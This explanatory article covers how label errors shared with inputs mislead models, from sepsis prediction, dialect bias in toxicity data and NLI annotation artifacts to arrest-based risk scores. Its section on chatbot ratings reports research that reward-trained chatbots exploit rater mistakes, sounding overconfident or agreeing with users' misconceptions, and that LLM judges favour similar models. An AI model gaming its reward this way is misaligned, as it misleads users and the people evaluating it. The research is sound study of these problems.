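The gap between the developer's results and those in Michigan has several possible causes. Cross and colleagues list the Epic model as an example of sample selection bias, in which the patients a model is used on differ from those in its training data. Wong and colleagues may also have defined sepsis differently from the developer, in which case some of the gap would come from the labels. Neither explanation can account for the decline in the 2024 evaluation, because Kamran and colleagues kept the hospital and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only which predictions they counted.

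A device can also cause a shared error. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin, and Kulkarni and Visweswaran describe systematic differences in its accuracy between racial groups. It tends to overestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. If its readings serve both as predictors in a sepsis model and as evidence of lung failure in the label, a patient with darker skin can look too healthy in both. The model would then give that patient a low score, which would appear correct when checked against the record, even if the doctor had made no mistake.

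## What happens when people or AI models write the labels?

In the health-care cases, clinicians and hospitals wrote the labels during their own work, and developers used them later. For other tasks, developers pay annotators to label each input, for example by deciding whether a comment is toxic or which of two chatbot answers is better. The annotators read the same text as the model, so if something in the text regularly leads them to the wrong label, the model can learn to predict the mistake from the same cue.

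Suppose some comments in a dataset contain slang that the annotators do not use. Comments with and without slang are equally likely to be toxic (20%), and the annotators recognise all the toxic ones. They also mark 30% of the harmless comments with slang as toxic, but only 5% of the harmless comments without it. The recorded rate of toxicity is then 44% for comments with slang (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30) and 24% for the rest. A model trained on these labels learns to associate slang with a chance of toxicity that is 20 percentage points higher, although the true rates are equal.

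The comments contain no measurement error, but their slang accurately predicts the error in the labels, just as a patient's sex does when doctors underdiagnose women.

### Dialect and toxicity

The best-known real case concerns tweets in African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, and estimated from each tweet's words the probability that it was in this dialect. That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection, of 24,783 tweets, and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the second, of about 100,000 tweets.

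The researchers then trained a neural network on each collection. The first network classed 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English typical of White users. Yet its accuracy was higher for tweets in African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Both figures for African American English can be correct only if annotators had marked at least 87% of the test tweets in the dialect as offensive. A network that marked nearly all of them as offensive would seldom disagree with the labels, and a developer who compared only accuracy would conclude that it worked better for this dialect.

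The annotators decided which tweets counted as inoffensive, so the 46.3% may be too low. Suppose 500 tweets are harmless but the annotators mark 200 of them as offensive. A network that reproduces those 200 mistakes and flags 46.3% of the other 300 flags 339 harmless tweets, or 68% of the 500.

Sap and colleagues tested whether the annotators were part of the cause by having new groups of workers rate 1,351 tweets. Workers who saw only the text said that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The share fell to 33.1% among workers who also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. Because the groups rated the same tweets, the difference came from the annotators.

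This does not establish which ratings were right, because the study had no reference labels. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The study also applied its networks to 5.4 million tweets by people who had reported their own race, and the networks were 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans "offensive". To treat this gap as bias, the researchers had to assume that tweets in every dialect are equally toxic on average.

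A competing explanation is that the annotators labelled the tweets correctly but the collection was unrepresentative. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) notes that a model could learn a spurious link between dialect and abuse even from perfect labels. The first collection began with a search for 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. If some of those terms are common in African American English, the search would find an unrepresentative sample of tweets in the dialect. Ratings fell when workers learned which dialect a tweet was in, which suggests that annotator error explains part of the correlation but doesn't show how much.

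Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all of them, according to the overview *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), by Sap and other colleagues, found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, while the annotators' own race made no difference.

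### When one worker writes both the text and the label

In the toxicity data, the text existed before anyone labelled it. In datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, workers often start from the label and write a sentence to fit it. Researchers show a worker one sentence, the premise, and ask for three new ones, called hypotheses. One must be true given the premise (entailment), one may be true (neutral), and one must be false (contradiction).

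*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that workers developed habits, perhaps partly because their instructions included an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label | Hypothesis in the instructions | Habits in the workers' hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are animals outdoors." | General words such as "animal" and "outdoors"; short sentences |
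| Neutral | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | Added purposes, causes and adjectives; long sentences |
| Contradiction | "The pets are sitting on a couch." | "Nobody", "no", "sleeping", "cat" |

Without the premise, a simple text classifier correctly labeled 67% of the test cases in SNLI, a large collection built in this way. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a more varied collection, the classifier scored about 53%. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier must have relied on the workers' habits.

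As Gururangan and colleagues point out, these habits do not make any single example incorrect. A hypothesis with "nobody" in it may really contradict its premise. The word is therefore a shortcut, like the water behind the waterbirds, and not a spurious proxy feature, so more accurate labels would not remove it. As in hospital coding, however, a single source shaped both the input and the label. Here that source is the worker, and held-out examples from the same workers contain the same habits.

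Three of the best models of the time did better on examples that the classifier had solved without the premise. On SNLI, the strongest model scored 93.4% on these examples and 72.7% on the rest. The rest may also have been harder for other reasons, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the models relied on the workers' habits.

Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem. If a developer removes all contradictions that contain "no", the word becomes a clue to the other two classes instead. The clues in SNLI remain useful to models, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again lists "not", "nobody" and "never" among the strongest signs of contradiction.

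Habits also differ between workers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models use these differences. They trained BERT, a language model then close to the best available, on MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few workers had written most of the examples in each dataset.

The researchers first gave the model the writer's identity as an extra input. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance. They then trained the model to recognise the five most productive writers from the text alone, which worked well for CommonsenseQA and poorly for MultiNLI. The text may therefore still identify the writer after a developer deletes the name, just as the length of a patient's history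 can reveal the hospital.

For the most direct test, Geva and colleagues left some writers' examples out of the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of these unseen writers was about 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, it was lower for only about half of the groups. To check whether the unseen writers had just written harder questions, the researchers moved some of a prolific writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 percentage points, on both sets of multiple-choice questions. It barely changed on MultiNLI, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples.

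A random split would have hidden this weakness by putting the same writers in both the training and test data. But the study shows that models rely on who wrote an example, not necessarily on that person's mistakes. Knowing the writer can improve predictions even when the marked answer is correct, because a person often writes the same kind of wrong option for multiple-choice questions.

### Errors from the item, the annotator and the occasion

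*From Ground Truth to Measurement* sets out a general account of how annotators go wrong. For annotator i, item j and occasion t, it models the label as

Y = μj + βj + ρi + σijt

Here μj is the item's true value and the other three terms are errors. The item's error, βj, might come from an ambiguous sentence that misleads everyone. The annotator's error, ρi, might come from a lack of medical knowledge, and the occasion's error, σijt, from tiredness. When the labels are categories, the sum determines the probability that the annotator chooses the correct category.

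A model can learn labeling errors only to the extent that its inputs predict them. Errors caused by the occasion, such as the annotator being tired, will usually look random to the model because the text contains no information about them. An annotator's errors become predictable if the text reveals who the annotator was, as in the multiple-choice questions. Errors caused by the item itself are the most dangerous, because the model takes the item as input.

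This error is also the hardest to detect, because μj and βj both belong to the item and repeated labels can be used to estimate only their sum. If slang misleads every annotator, averaging their labels removes much of the error that varies by annotator or occasion, but none of the error from slang.

For subjective tasks, the framework adds a term, δij, for lasting differences in what annotators believe the right label is. Each annotator then has a personal truth, μj + δij, so two people can disagree about whether sarcasm is offensive without either being mistaken.

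The paper applied the framework to 500 natural language inference items. Four annotators labelled each item and explained their choices. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own. The paper analysed two definitions of error.

| | Error = differs from the consensus | Error = the annotator later rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
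| Variation between annotators | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Variation between occasions | 0.22 | Not estimated |
| Odds of error for ambiguous items, relative to others | 9.05 | 0.68 |

The first three rows give standard deviations on the log-odds scale. Errors depended mostly on the item when measured against the consensus, but almost entirely on the annotator when measured against that annotator's own later judgement. People were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items. The paper concludes that personal truths describe these data better than a single shared truth.

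The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Four annotators are too few to estimate how much annotators vary in general. The odds of 9.05 are partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. Neither definition would detect a mistake that all four people made and later confirmed, since it would match both the consensus and each annotator's own judgment. The paper acknowledges that people may agree because they share a rule of thumb, such as giving too much weight to words that appear in both sentences.

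The researchers tested whether five simple properties of the text, including sentence length and word overlap, predicted departures from the consensus. Only one did, the presence of a negation in one sentence but not the other, and its effect disappeared once they accounted for ambiguity. This is mildly reassuring because a model trained on these labels would find few obvious cues to the errors, though a neural network could use subtler ones.

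### Ratings that train language models

Companies that build chatbots also use annotators to teach them which answers to give. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with a high predicted reward. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the person picks answer A over answer B is

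1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

where rA and rB are the rewards. If annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns to give it an extra ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41.

This 0.41 may not be an error if the ratings are meant to measure what people like, since some people may like long answers. But if the ratings are meant to measure accuracy, the bonus for length is label error, and the reward model has learned a spurious proxy feature.

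Researchers can distinguish rater error from a taste for a particular style by changing an answer's style and checking its content independently. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write more or less assertively, then compared the mistakes that crowd workers reported with the mistakes that the researchers found. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive answers. This was rater error, because a taste for confident writing cannot explain why someone overlooks a false statement.

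Agreement with the user is harder to interpret, because the user's belief may be true, in which case the answer that agrees with it is also the better one. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed an existing set of human comparisons and found that a match with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The paper also looked at false beliefs and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception to a correct one. Both studies used answers from models of 2023 or earlier, so the size of these effects may have changed.

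Language models that rate answers are also influenced by the length of an answer, the order in which the answers appear and a preference for their own writing, according to *JABER* (2026). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that human annotators sometimes prefer wordy answers too.

Labellers' preferences for longer answers and for the first answer shown affect training differently. Preferring the first answer is clearly an error, since position has no effect on quality. But a reward model usually scores each answer separately, without information about its position, so this error acts as random noise if the developer randomises the order. Length is visible in every answer, so the reward model can learn to prefer longer ones. That preference is harder to call an error, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

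Training on the reward then makes the problem worse. A toxicity classifier that has learned annotators' mistakes repeats them on comments that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot can change its answers to exploit them. Suppose the reward is T + 0.5M, where T is an answer's quality and M is how confident it sounds, and the two are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If the developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, its quality will average 1.58 standard deviations above the mean, and its confidence 0.79. Choosing by quality alone would give 1.77 and 0. Selecting by reward therefore still improves the answers, but it also makes them sound more confident than their quality warrants.

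### How often do AI models make the same mistake?

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and some combine several models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. This works only if the models make different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models made the same error on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, with 349 models and up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

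Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Errors in the answer key could partly explain why models' mistakes look more alike as the models improve. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are marked as making the same error. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, and two models make their own mistakes independently. If each answers half of the questions correctly, they will agree on 34% of the questions where both are marked wrong, which is close to chance. If each answers 95% correctly, they will agree on 89%. Most models in these studies were less than 95% accurate,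 though, and a faulty key cannot explain the overlap among weak models.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured each model's error as its difference from a human rating. These errors were strongly correlated too. The same caution applies, because any mistake in the human rating enters every model's measured error. If the human's and the models' errors are all independent and have the same variance, two models' measured errors will correlate at 0.5.

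Forecasts of real events avoid the problem of a faulty answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. However, forecasters' errors can correlate without a shared bias. If an event with a 10% chance happens, everyone who gave it that probability is wrong by the same amount, so the errors of two forecasters who always gave the correct probability would have a correlation of 1. The 0.77 correlation therefore shows that a second model adds little to the first, but not that both misjudged the events.

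*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question in a test of Colombian law, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper attributes this to attractive wrong options, which resemble the ambiguous items that mislead every human annotator. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

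The correlation need not be large to matter. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The number of independent judges that would provide the same information is roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. For ten judges this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. The errors of the most accurate recent models were more strongly correlated, including those of models from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

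### When similar models label, learn and judge

Shared measurement error in the strict sense arises when a single AI model produces both the label and some of the predictors. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe how social scientists use language models to turn texts into variables, such as the tone of an advertisement or whether a post accuses officials of corruption. If one model codes a post for both tone and accusations of corruption, and misreads a joke as an accusation, it may record both a hostile tone and an accusation. The two variables then agree because of the misreading. Using a different model for each variable would reduce this problem but might not remove it, since some texts may be difficult for all the models.

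A model trained on another model's labels does not always copy that model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues had small language models label data for larger ones across 15 language tasks, and also trained the larger models on correct labels for comparison. They focused on test cases that the small model got wrong but the larger model got right after training on correct labels. The larger models trained on the small models' labels were still right in 72% of those cases. They already had much of the necessary knowledge, and training on flawed labels was enough to get them to use it.

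The larger models gained more on tasks where their errors had initially differed more from the small model's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. This makes sense if a model can avoid copying a mistake only when the mistake conflicts with what it has already learned. But the study does not establish cause, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

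Test data from a different AI model may not reveal the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had several language models write hypotheses, as the crowd workers had for SNLI. The models' sentences also contained clues to the label. Classifiers that learned these clues from one model's sentences worked much better on other models' sentences than on sentences written by people, so the models probably write in similar ways.

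Similarity between models also affects how they judge each other. When a language model marks answers without a key, it relies on its own knowledge, so it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, often most strongly when the models came from the same company as the judge. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge gives no credit for a correct answer that differs from its own. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one version of Qwen judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across nine judges, similar models received higher marks even after controlling for accuracy.

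The effects can build up when similar models write the labels, learn from them and judge the results. Suppose one model labels 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A second model trained on these labels repeats 150 of the mistakes and answers the other 850 questions correctly. A third model judges the second model's answers by comparing them with its own. The judge is wrong on 180 questions, and on 135 of these it gives the same wrong answer as the second model.

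| | Number of answers | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Second model right, judge right | 805 | Correct |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 135 | Correct |
| Second model right, judge wrong | 45 | Wrong |
| Second model wrong, judge right | 15 | Wrong |

The second model's accuracy is 94% when measured by the judge, but its true accuracy is 85%. An equally accurate judge whose errors were independent of the model's would give a figure of about 71%, because it would reject many correct answers and accept few wrong ones. Of the 60 answers that the similar judge rejects, 45 are correct. If the developer replaced those 60 with the judge's answers and retrained the second model, the new labels would contain 180 mistakes, 30 more than the original answers.

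## Does giving the model more features help or hurt?

Developers often hear that they should give a model every input they have, an approach critics call the "kitchen sink." The reasoning is that, with enough data, an extra input can't do harm because the model will learn to use it if it carries information and ignore it if it doesn't. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a textbook on criminal risk assessment by Richard Berk and articles on clinical prediction by Charles Manski and others as examples of this view.

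The reasoning is correct if the label is the true value. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that it also generally holds if the label differs from the true value only by independent random noise. But it fails in the hospital example, where adding X2 made the model better at predicting the label and worse at predicting illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues work out when this happens, using arrests as a proxy label for crime.

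### Why an arrest record means less in a heavily policed area

In the United States, judges often rely partly on a statistical risk score when deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. The score should reflect the risk of future crime, but the data contain only later arrests and convictions, which also depend on where the police are. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. Another study measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for actual speeding.

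Their model has five variables: how heavily the police patrol a person's neighbourhood, the person's offending in each of two periods, and the person's arrests in each period. Offending and policing both raise the number of arrests, and people who offend more in one period tend to offend more in the next. A developer wants to predict later offending but uses later arrests as the training label. Policing affects both this label and a predictor, earlier arrests, so it is a source of shared measurement error.

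Suppose the police make an arrest for one in five offences in a heavily policed area and one in twenty elsewhere. If two people each had two arrests last year, the one in the heavily policed area probably committed about 10 offences and the other about 40. Suppose everyone's offending then moves halfway towards an average of 20 offences the following year. The person in the heavily policed area commits 15 offences and is arrested three times on average, while the other commits 30 and is arrested 1.5 times on average. A model that takes the neighbourhood into account will correctly predict twice as many arrests for the person who commits half as many offences. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score, which is also wrong about their offending but does not reverse their order.

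To simulate this, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues gave every variable a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They set three links to 0.4: from policing to arrests, from offending to arrests, and from earlier to later offending. They varied a fourth, between neighbourhood and offending. The table gives the resulting weights and mean squared errors when the fourth link is zero, meaning that people offend equally everywhere.

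| Model | Weight on past arrests | Weight on neighbourhood | Error on later arrests | Error on later offending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only | 0.22 | – | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Both inputs, trained on true offending | 0.19 | −0.08 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1, so adding the neighbourhood improves the prediction of arrests but makes the prediction of offending worse than having no model. The last row shows that a model should use the neighbourhood to subtract a little from the score of someone in a heavily policed area, because that person needed fewer offences to build up the same record.

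When neighbourhood is more strongly linked to offending, it provides real information about crime, and once the link is strong enough, the model that includes neighbourhood predicts offending better than the model without it.

### When to leave a feature out

The theorem in the paper covers any proxy label. Let T be the true value, Y the proxy label, X the features already in the model and Z the feature that the developer might add. Let f(X) be the best prediction of Y from X alone, and f(X, Z) the best prediction of Y from both. Adding Z changes the mean squared error on the true value by

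E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2·E[Cov(f(X, Z), T | X)]

The difference between the first two terms is the amount by which Z reduces the error on the label, and it is never negative. It enters the formula with a plus sign, so the whole reduction is added to the error on the true value unless the last term offsets it. The last term measures whether, among cases with the same X, the new predictions are higher where the true value is higher. If they are lower there, or unrelated to the true value, adding Z increases the error on the true value.

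The corollary gives a simpler rule for a single feature, Z, whose effect on the prediction is linear. The developer should drop Z if, among cases with the same X, it is correlated with the proxy label but not with the true value, or if the two correlations have opposite signs. In the arrest model, among people with the same number of past arrests, those in heavily policed areas have more later arrests and, if neighbourhood has little effect on offending, commit fewer later offences. The correlations then have opposite signs, so the developer should leave the neighbourhood out.

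Opposite signs are enough to justify dropping a feature, but a feature can do harm without them. Let C_Y be the average covariance between Z and the label among cases with the same X, let C_T be the same for the true value, and let c be the weight on Z. In the linear case, the formula above becomes

c × (C_Y − 2·C_T)

Since c has the same sign as C_Y, the feature helps only if C_T shares that sign and is more than half the size of C_Y. For X2 in the hospital example, c is 0.25, C_Y is 0.5 and C_T is 0, which gives the increase of 0.125 calculated earlier. In Mikhaeil and colleagues' formulation of the arrest model, C_T is positive when the link between neighbourhood and offending exceeds about 0.09, but adding the neighbourhood improves the prediction of offending only when the link exceeds about 0.38. A developer who checked only the signs would keep a harmful feature when the link is between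 these values.

A developer can calculate C_Y from the data but not C_T, which depends on the true values. Deciding whether to include a feature therefore requires an assumption about how the records were produced, even though the kitchen-sink approach was meant to avoid such assumptions.

### Arrests and health costs

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then turned to data on 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic White people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The later arrests in these data are real, but nobody knows who committed further offences, so the researchers simulated this. They gave each person a probability of reoffending whose log-odds were

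−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

where Z is 1 if the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests, and 0 otherwise. The number ρ says how much more or less likely people in such districts are to reoffend than others with the same age and record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the probability is 43% outside these districts. Inside them, it is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5.

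The researchers trained one model on age and past arrests, which many existing risk tools use, and another that also used the district. They trained both to predict real later arrests, then measured how well each distinguished simulated reoffenders from other people. The simpler model did better when ρ was negative, and the one with the district did better when ρ was sufficiently positive.

The simulation shows what follows from different beliefs about crime but can't show which belief is right. It may also overstate how well past arrests predict crime, because its coefficients for age and past arrests approximate those of a regression predicting later arrests. This assumes that a person's record predicts crime about as well as it predicts arrest.

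The other case study used the health-cost data released by Obermeyer and colleagues, which are synthetic to protect patients but approximate the relationships in the original records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 predictors covering demographics, current health and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The researchers checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Selecting patients with the smaller model placed more of these high-need patients and more Black patients in the care programme, however many places it had.

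The test label here came from data rather than an assumed formula, which makes this result more convincing than the one on arrests. But doctors' recording habits affect both the count of chronic diseases and many measures of current health, so part of the smaller model's advantage could come from habits that persist from year to year.

The researchers also chose the 22 excluded predictors by judgement. Past spending is an obvious candidate for exclusion when the label is future spending. A developer with thousands of columns and no such obvious candidates would find the rule much harder to apply.

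### Keeping the feature and modelling the error

Mikhaeil and colleagues argue that a developer can do better than drop the feature. Neighbourhood is useful information if the model subtracts its effect on arrests, as in the last row of the table above. They propose a Bayesian measurement model, which treats the true value as an unknown quantity and includes an explicit description of how it produces the label. A simplified version for each period is

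- offending = b × neighbourhood + other causes
- arrests = a × neighbourhood + g × offending + random error

A further assumption links a person's offending in the two periods. The model then estimates offending from the recorded arrests and the neighbourhood.

The data alone show only the total effect of neighbourhood on arrests, a + b·g, so they cannot determine all of these numbers. A total of 0.4 could come from policing alone (a = 0.4, b = 0), or from a mixture of policing and crime (a = 0.2, b = 0.5, g = 0.4). More arrest records would not distinguish these cases. The developer must use outside knowledge to set a prior for b and g, which is a range of plausible values that the analysis starts from.

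In a simulation of the arrest model, Mikhaeil and colleagues centred the priors for b and g on the correct values, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The measurement model predicted offending better than both ordinary regressions, and about as well as a model trained on true offending, however strongly neighbourhood was linked to offending. Its errors were uncorrelated with neighbourhood, while the errors of both regressions depended on it. Removing neighbourhood from the measurement model slightly reduced its accuracy and made its errors correlate with neighbourhood.

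Those results depend on priors that were almost exactly right. When the researchers supplied wrong values for b or g, accuracy fell, and a wrong value for b also brought back the differences between neighbourhoods. They acknowledge that the true crime rate cannot be observed, so predictions of crime from arrests will always reflect what the developer assumes about crime.

The gain from using a feature correctly, rather than dropping it, can also be small. In the table, where offending does not depend on neighbourhood, the error is 0.98 when neighbourhood is left out, 0.97 when it is used correctly, and 1.14 when it is included in an ordinary regression. Dropping the feature therefore gives most of the improvement over ordinary regression. A developer can decide to drop it with only a rough idea of how it relates to the true value, whereas building a measurement model requires reasonably accurate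 numbers.

Good estimates of how label errors differ between groups are sometimes available. Mikhaeil and colleagues also studied diabetes in a US health survey that asked people whether they had been diagnosed and measured their blood sugar. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of people with diabetes who had no health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance, so insurance status predicts errors in the diagnosis label. If 14% of each group had diabetes, about 10% of the uninsured and 12% of the insured would have a diagnosis.

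Leaving out insurance would stop the model from treating the uninsured as healthier, but its predictions would still be too low for both groups. The measurement model can also correct the overall level. It assumes that diabetes has an underlying severity and a doctor diagnoses it only when the severity passes a threshold, which is higher for people without insurance. Mikhaeil and colleagues set the thresholds to match the published shares of undiagnosed cases and assumed that nobody received a false diagnosis.

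They trained every model on reported diagnoses, apart from a benchmark that used the blood-sugar results, and judged them all by blood sugar.

| | Without insurance status | With insurance status | Measurement model | Trained on blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 85.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| Share of positive predictions that were correct | 57.4% | 57.3% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
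| Share of negative predictions that were correct | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

The measurement model did as well as the benchmark, but its advantage in classification was under half a percentage point. The improvement in predicted risks mattered more. Both ordinary regressions underestimated the risk of diabetes, and the one that used insurance status did so most for uninsured people. The measurement model's predictions closely matched the observed rates for both insured and uninsured people. These corrections may be unlawful if they use a protected characteristic such as race. Mikhaeil and colleagues raise this problem but do not try to solve it.

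### Can many bad predictors beat a few good ones?

Lee-St. John and colleagues, who favour many error-prone predictors over a few clean ones, come close to defending the kitchen sink.

The theory assumes that a small number of hidden states, such as heart disease or chronic inflammation, cause both the outcome and the predictors. Two things prevent a model from inferring these states. The first is predictor error, where the record is wrong. The second, termed structural uncertainty, is that even a correct record is an imperfect sign of the hidden state. For example, some people with heart disease have normal test results. Adding different predictors reduces both problems, while cleaning the data reduces only predictor error.

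For example, suppose half of all patients have a disease, and each possible sign of it appears in 70% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. A majority vote of five perfectly recorded signs is right for 84% of patients, and cleaning the data can't improve on that. If the hospital records each sign wrongly 10% of the time, a sign appears in the records of 66% of ill patients and 34% of healthy ones, but a majority vote of 51 such signs is right for about 99% of patients.

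Lee-St. John and colleagues prove more generally that, with m predictors, the chance of misjudging the hidden states is at most e^(−mR), where R depends on how well the predictors separate the two combinations of states that are hardest to tell apart. The chance of error therefore shrinks rapidly towards zero as predictors are added, but only if their errors are independent once we know the hidden states.

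A simulation to test the theory used data sets with four hidden states and 4,000 possible predictors. Half of the predictors were pure noise, and about 10% of recorded values were wrong. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was trained on 12,000 cases and tested on 3,000. It performed better with up to 1,500 faulty predictors than with no more than 32 error-free ones, even when the faulty predictors were chosen at random. However, the predictors' errors were independent and the labels were accurate, so the simulation did not test shared measurement error.

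Suppose, in the example with 51 signs, that a software fault affects 10% of patients and records every sign as present, whatever their health. Hardly anyone has all 51 signs, so a flexible model can recognise these records. If its training labels are accurate, it will correctly give these patients a 50% risk, because half of them are ill. Lee-St. John and colleagues hypothesise that models can often account for errors in this way, by treating a shared fault as an extra hidden state, but say that the conditions under which this works are still unclear.

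But if the fault also enters the disease in the field that supplies the label, all these patients will have positive labels, and the model will predict a risk of nearly 100% for them. Its accuracy will be about 99% according to the records and 94% in reality. Adding more signs can't raise its true accuracy above 95%, because it will always be wrong about the healthy patients whose records are faulty.

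The argument therefore covers errors in the predictors only when the same errors don't affect the label. This is why Lee-St. John and colleagues recommend "Dirty Inputs, Clean Targets": developers should spend their effort on correcting the label, which is a single column, and tolerate errors in the thousands of others. Their claim that the return on cleaning the label is "infinite" is an exaggeration, but the advice agrees with the theorem on excluding features. Once the label is right, more features help again. In the arrest model with true offending as the label, adding the neighbourhood to past arrests reduces the error slightly, from 0.974 to 0.970.

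Some of their other advice is riskier. They favour models that each hospital trains on its own records, because these models can learn from local habits, such as heavy use of a particular billing code. If the labels also come from those records, those habits are a likely source of error shared by the labels and predictors.

The same concern applies to the study that inspired the theory. A hospital in Abu Dhabi predicted first strokes and heart attacks for 588,105 patients, using between about 900 and 4,000 predictors selected from more than 32,000. Its predictions did better than the standard risk calculator's. If the outcomes came from the hospital's own records, part of that advantage could reflect local recording habits.

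When a developer does not trust the label, Lee-St. John and colleagues advise choosing predictors by how they correlate with one another, without using the label. This avoids selecting predictors because they predict label error. But predictors that share a source of error also correlate, so the method could select a group of them as signs of a hidden state.

### Restricting what the model can see

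The theorem gives a condition for removing a feature but does not help a developer find the harmful ones among thousands of columns. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) instead give the model only features that experts consider relevant. Sharad Goel co-wrote both papers.

They studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the true values. They then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by an average of b points each. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so the largest artificial gap between men and women averaged 5 points.

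Models usually receive such documents as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Isley and colleagues used about 1,000 numbers per application and left out explicit information about gender, but a model could still predict gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, where 50% is chance. Even after the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other obvious clues with neutral versions, the AUC was 81.2%.

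To measure how the biased labels affected predictions, they rewrote each application to make the applicant appear male or female and compared the two predicted scores. They proved that the average difference is

(difference with unbiased labels) + 2b × (change in the predicted probability that the applicant is male)

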